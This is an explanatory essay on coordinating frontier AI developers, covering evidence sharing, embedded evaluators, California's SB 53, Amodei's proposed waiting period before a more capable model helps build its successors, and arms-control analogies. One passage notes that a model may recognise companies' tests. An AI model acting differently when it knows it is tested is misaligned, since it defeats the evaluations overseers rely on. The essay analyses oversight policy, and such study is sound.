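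If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one deploys it is about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%, even though each developer is just as careful as before.

Sharing evidence can greatly reduce this chance. Suppose each developer's estimate of the system's value equals the true value plus a normally distributed error. If all five developers average their estimates and act on the result, independent errors mostly cancel out. The table also shows what happens if the errors are correlated.

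| Developers' errors | Each follows its own estimate | All follow the average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.2% |
| Half of the variance is common to all | 29% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Averaging developers' conclusions does not correct a mistake they all make. Developers that rely on similar tests could easily make the same mistake, since a model that recognises one company's test may recognise them all. They would learn more from sharing transcripts, incident reports and different kinds of tests than from comparing their conclusions.

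Developers also have to act on the information they share, and one way is to require a majority to approve deployment. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one deploys it is 41%. Requiring a majority reduces that to about 0.9%. Giving every developer a veto would be stricter, but it would block more safe systems. If each developer also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

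The calculation assumes that developers want the right answer. But a company that profits from a favourable judgement may discount its rivals' evidence, so someone without that interest probably has to make the decision or at least check it.

### What existing efforts bind

By December 2026, companies and governments had tried an open letter, outside evaluators, a White House accord, US-China talks, and laws.

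| Effort | What it binds | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Outside evaluators, with access that the company controls | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Six companies' safety controls, but not their speed | Auditors | No penalties |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Neither side's AI development | Each government | No penalties |
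| California's SB 53 | Large developers' safety disclosures, including on internal use | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The companies may not trust one another, so the letter could still help a little by giving each of them evidence that influential people at the others would accept a joint slowdown.

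Gan describes the accord's four layers of safety controls and audits, but argues that it won't slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% without a speed limit, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would offset some of the benefit by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. A common rule on research would reduce the risk to about 4%. The starting risk is an assumption, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

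A voluntary limit on speed would be unstable in the same model. If all the laboratories adopted the pace that was best for them as a group, each would gain by speeding up again.

Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* describes a first meeting between the two governments on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and a joint statement that November that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel doesn't limit anyone's AI development, but it could be valuable in an emergency if it helped one government convince the other that runaway agents, not its own military, had launched an attack.

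Laws are the only efforts that carry fines, and some of them cover how developers use models internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their own models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar transparency law. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear whether they cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

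Transparency laws can make a company's promises public, but they don't ensure that those promises are adequate. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy. He worries that less willing companies could write reports that satisfy the law but reveal very little.

### Evaluators who work inside

Embedded evaluators could address the secrecy problem most directly. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in September, and OpenAI made the same pledge. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

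Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, though thezvi says that neither company has given them all the access it promised. Evaluators can't confirm that a training run has stopped if they can't look at it, and they can't do much for a competitor waiting for proof if they need the company's permission to publish.

Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

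METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it has published how much of its evidence Anthropic redacted, which a captured evaluator would have little reason to do. The Accenture contract seems more concerning, because a firm that earns an average of $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep it happy. Banks don't choose their own examiners, so the comparison to bank examination would hold better if a public body selected the evaluators and decided what they could publish.

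### Amodei's proposals

Amodei proposed three steps in September, the first of which was embedded evaluators. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hindered this. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips.

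He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment.

By November he was asking for a law based on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in some detail:

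1. Frontier companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
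4. A much more capable model can't help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can block models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety hasn't improved to match.

Amodei's position had changed quickly. In June, he compared AI models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and asked for a power to stop companies from deploying unsafe models. The November version also covers training and internal use.

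The 60-to-90-day wait is the most novel part. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker. To see how it could work, suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model, and research becomes 1.5 times as fast with each new model.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Second | Day 300 | Day 330 |
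| Third | Day 380 | Day 440 |
| Fourth | Day 433 | Day 520 |
| Fifth | Day 469 | Day 577 |

The wait adds only 30 days at first but 108 days by the fifth model, so it slows the developer most when progress is fastest. Without it, the intervals between models would shrink so quickly that the developer would build infinitely many by day 540, though limits on computing power or the length of experiments would intervene first. With the wait, progress still accelerates, but the developer finishes the fourth model before the third is allowed to work on it. People therefore have at least some time to study each model before it influences its successors.

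The rule applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a company could avoid it by moving forward in many small steps and saying that none of them qualified. Regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait, using a measure of capability that the company couldn't easily manipulate.

### Who gains from a slower frontier?

A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies' requests for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar. The American Conservative expects expensive rules to keep new companies out, and notes that restricting open models would remove a major long-term competitor.

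Amodei wants binding law because he agrees that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. His proposal also exempts small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A typical start-up falls far below those limits, but a well-funded challenger could cross them just as it was catching up, so the exemption addresses only part of the objection.

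Critics are probably right that Anthropic would benefit. But it would benefit from almost any slowdown its leaders could support, so this is poor evidence about whether the rule is good. Who writes the details matters more. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's June proposal did limit the blocking power to four named risks and call for protection against political favouritism, but it did not specify how that protection would work.

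A limit on the rate of progress would also be difficult to enforce because nobody has agreed on a unit. A commenter quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* supported a speed limit but had no idea how to measure it. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because a regulator can count days, but someone must still decide when the count begins and check what the model is doing in the meantime.

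### Too little?

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei replies that a halt is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build the technology first, and would give up great benefits. thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, since only some of his reasons depend on China.

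Amodei doesn't propose values for the capability thresholds, so it's unclear how strict the law would be. High thresholds would permit nearly everything companies already plan to do, while low ones could amount to a ban until safety methods improved. His voluntary measures are small by his own standard. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that is about 9 to 17 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay.

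Congress may soon be more receptive. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control in January 2027. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Trump has opposed a slowdown.

### What nuclear treaties can teach

Supporters of a deal with China often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while preparing for war with each other. Amodei's September essay mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). A few months earlier, according to Scientific American, Anthropic had suggested intermediate-range missile agreements as a loose model. These cases are good evidence that hostile governments can agree on limits that benefit both.

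The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on nuclear arms control partly because each could see what the other was doing. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The first SALT agreements, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite.

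Coordination is weak partly because AI training is hard to monitor. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* argues that a pact would slow only the United States, because satellites can't observe AI progress and outside inspectors couldn't check companies under an authoritarian government. This argument is strong against a treaty based on trust, but weaker against one that covers large data centres, which inspectors could visit. The inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were running without learning either side's secrets.

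Governments also gave up much less by limiting missiles than they would by limiting AI, because missiles don't write software or earn revenue. Private companies build the most capable AI, and they move faster than diplomats. The first SALT talks took about two and a half years, while Anthropic released new frontier models in both September and November 2026. Amodei has called a joint speed limit "very difficult" because of AI's military value, as quoted in *Silly* (2026), a post on A Plebe's Site, a blog hostile to the idea.

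Even successful treaties can break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) recommends that a successor focus on inspections and shared information before numerical limits. The same order would suit AI. The two governments could exchange incident reports and test results long before either trusted the other to stop training.

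Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise on AI and national security, don't expect a treaty. Jeremie says in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty would have to get through the Senate. The brothers think Trump and Xi are more likely to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people. But Jeremie adds that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. Unless someone develops it before such an accident, both leaders could want to stop but be unable to prove to each other that they had.
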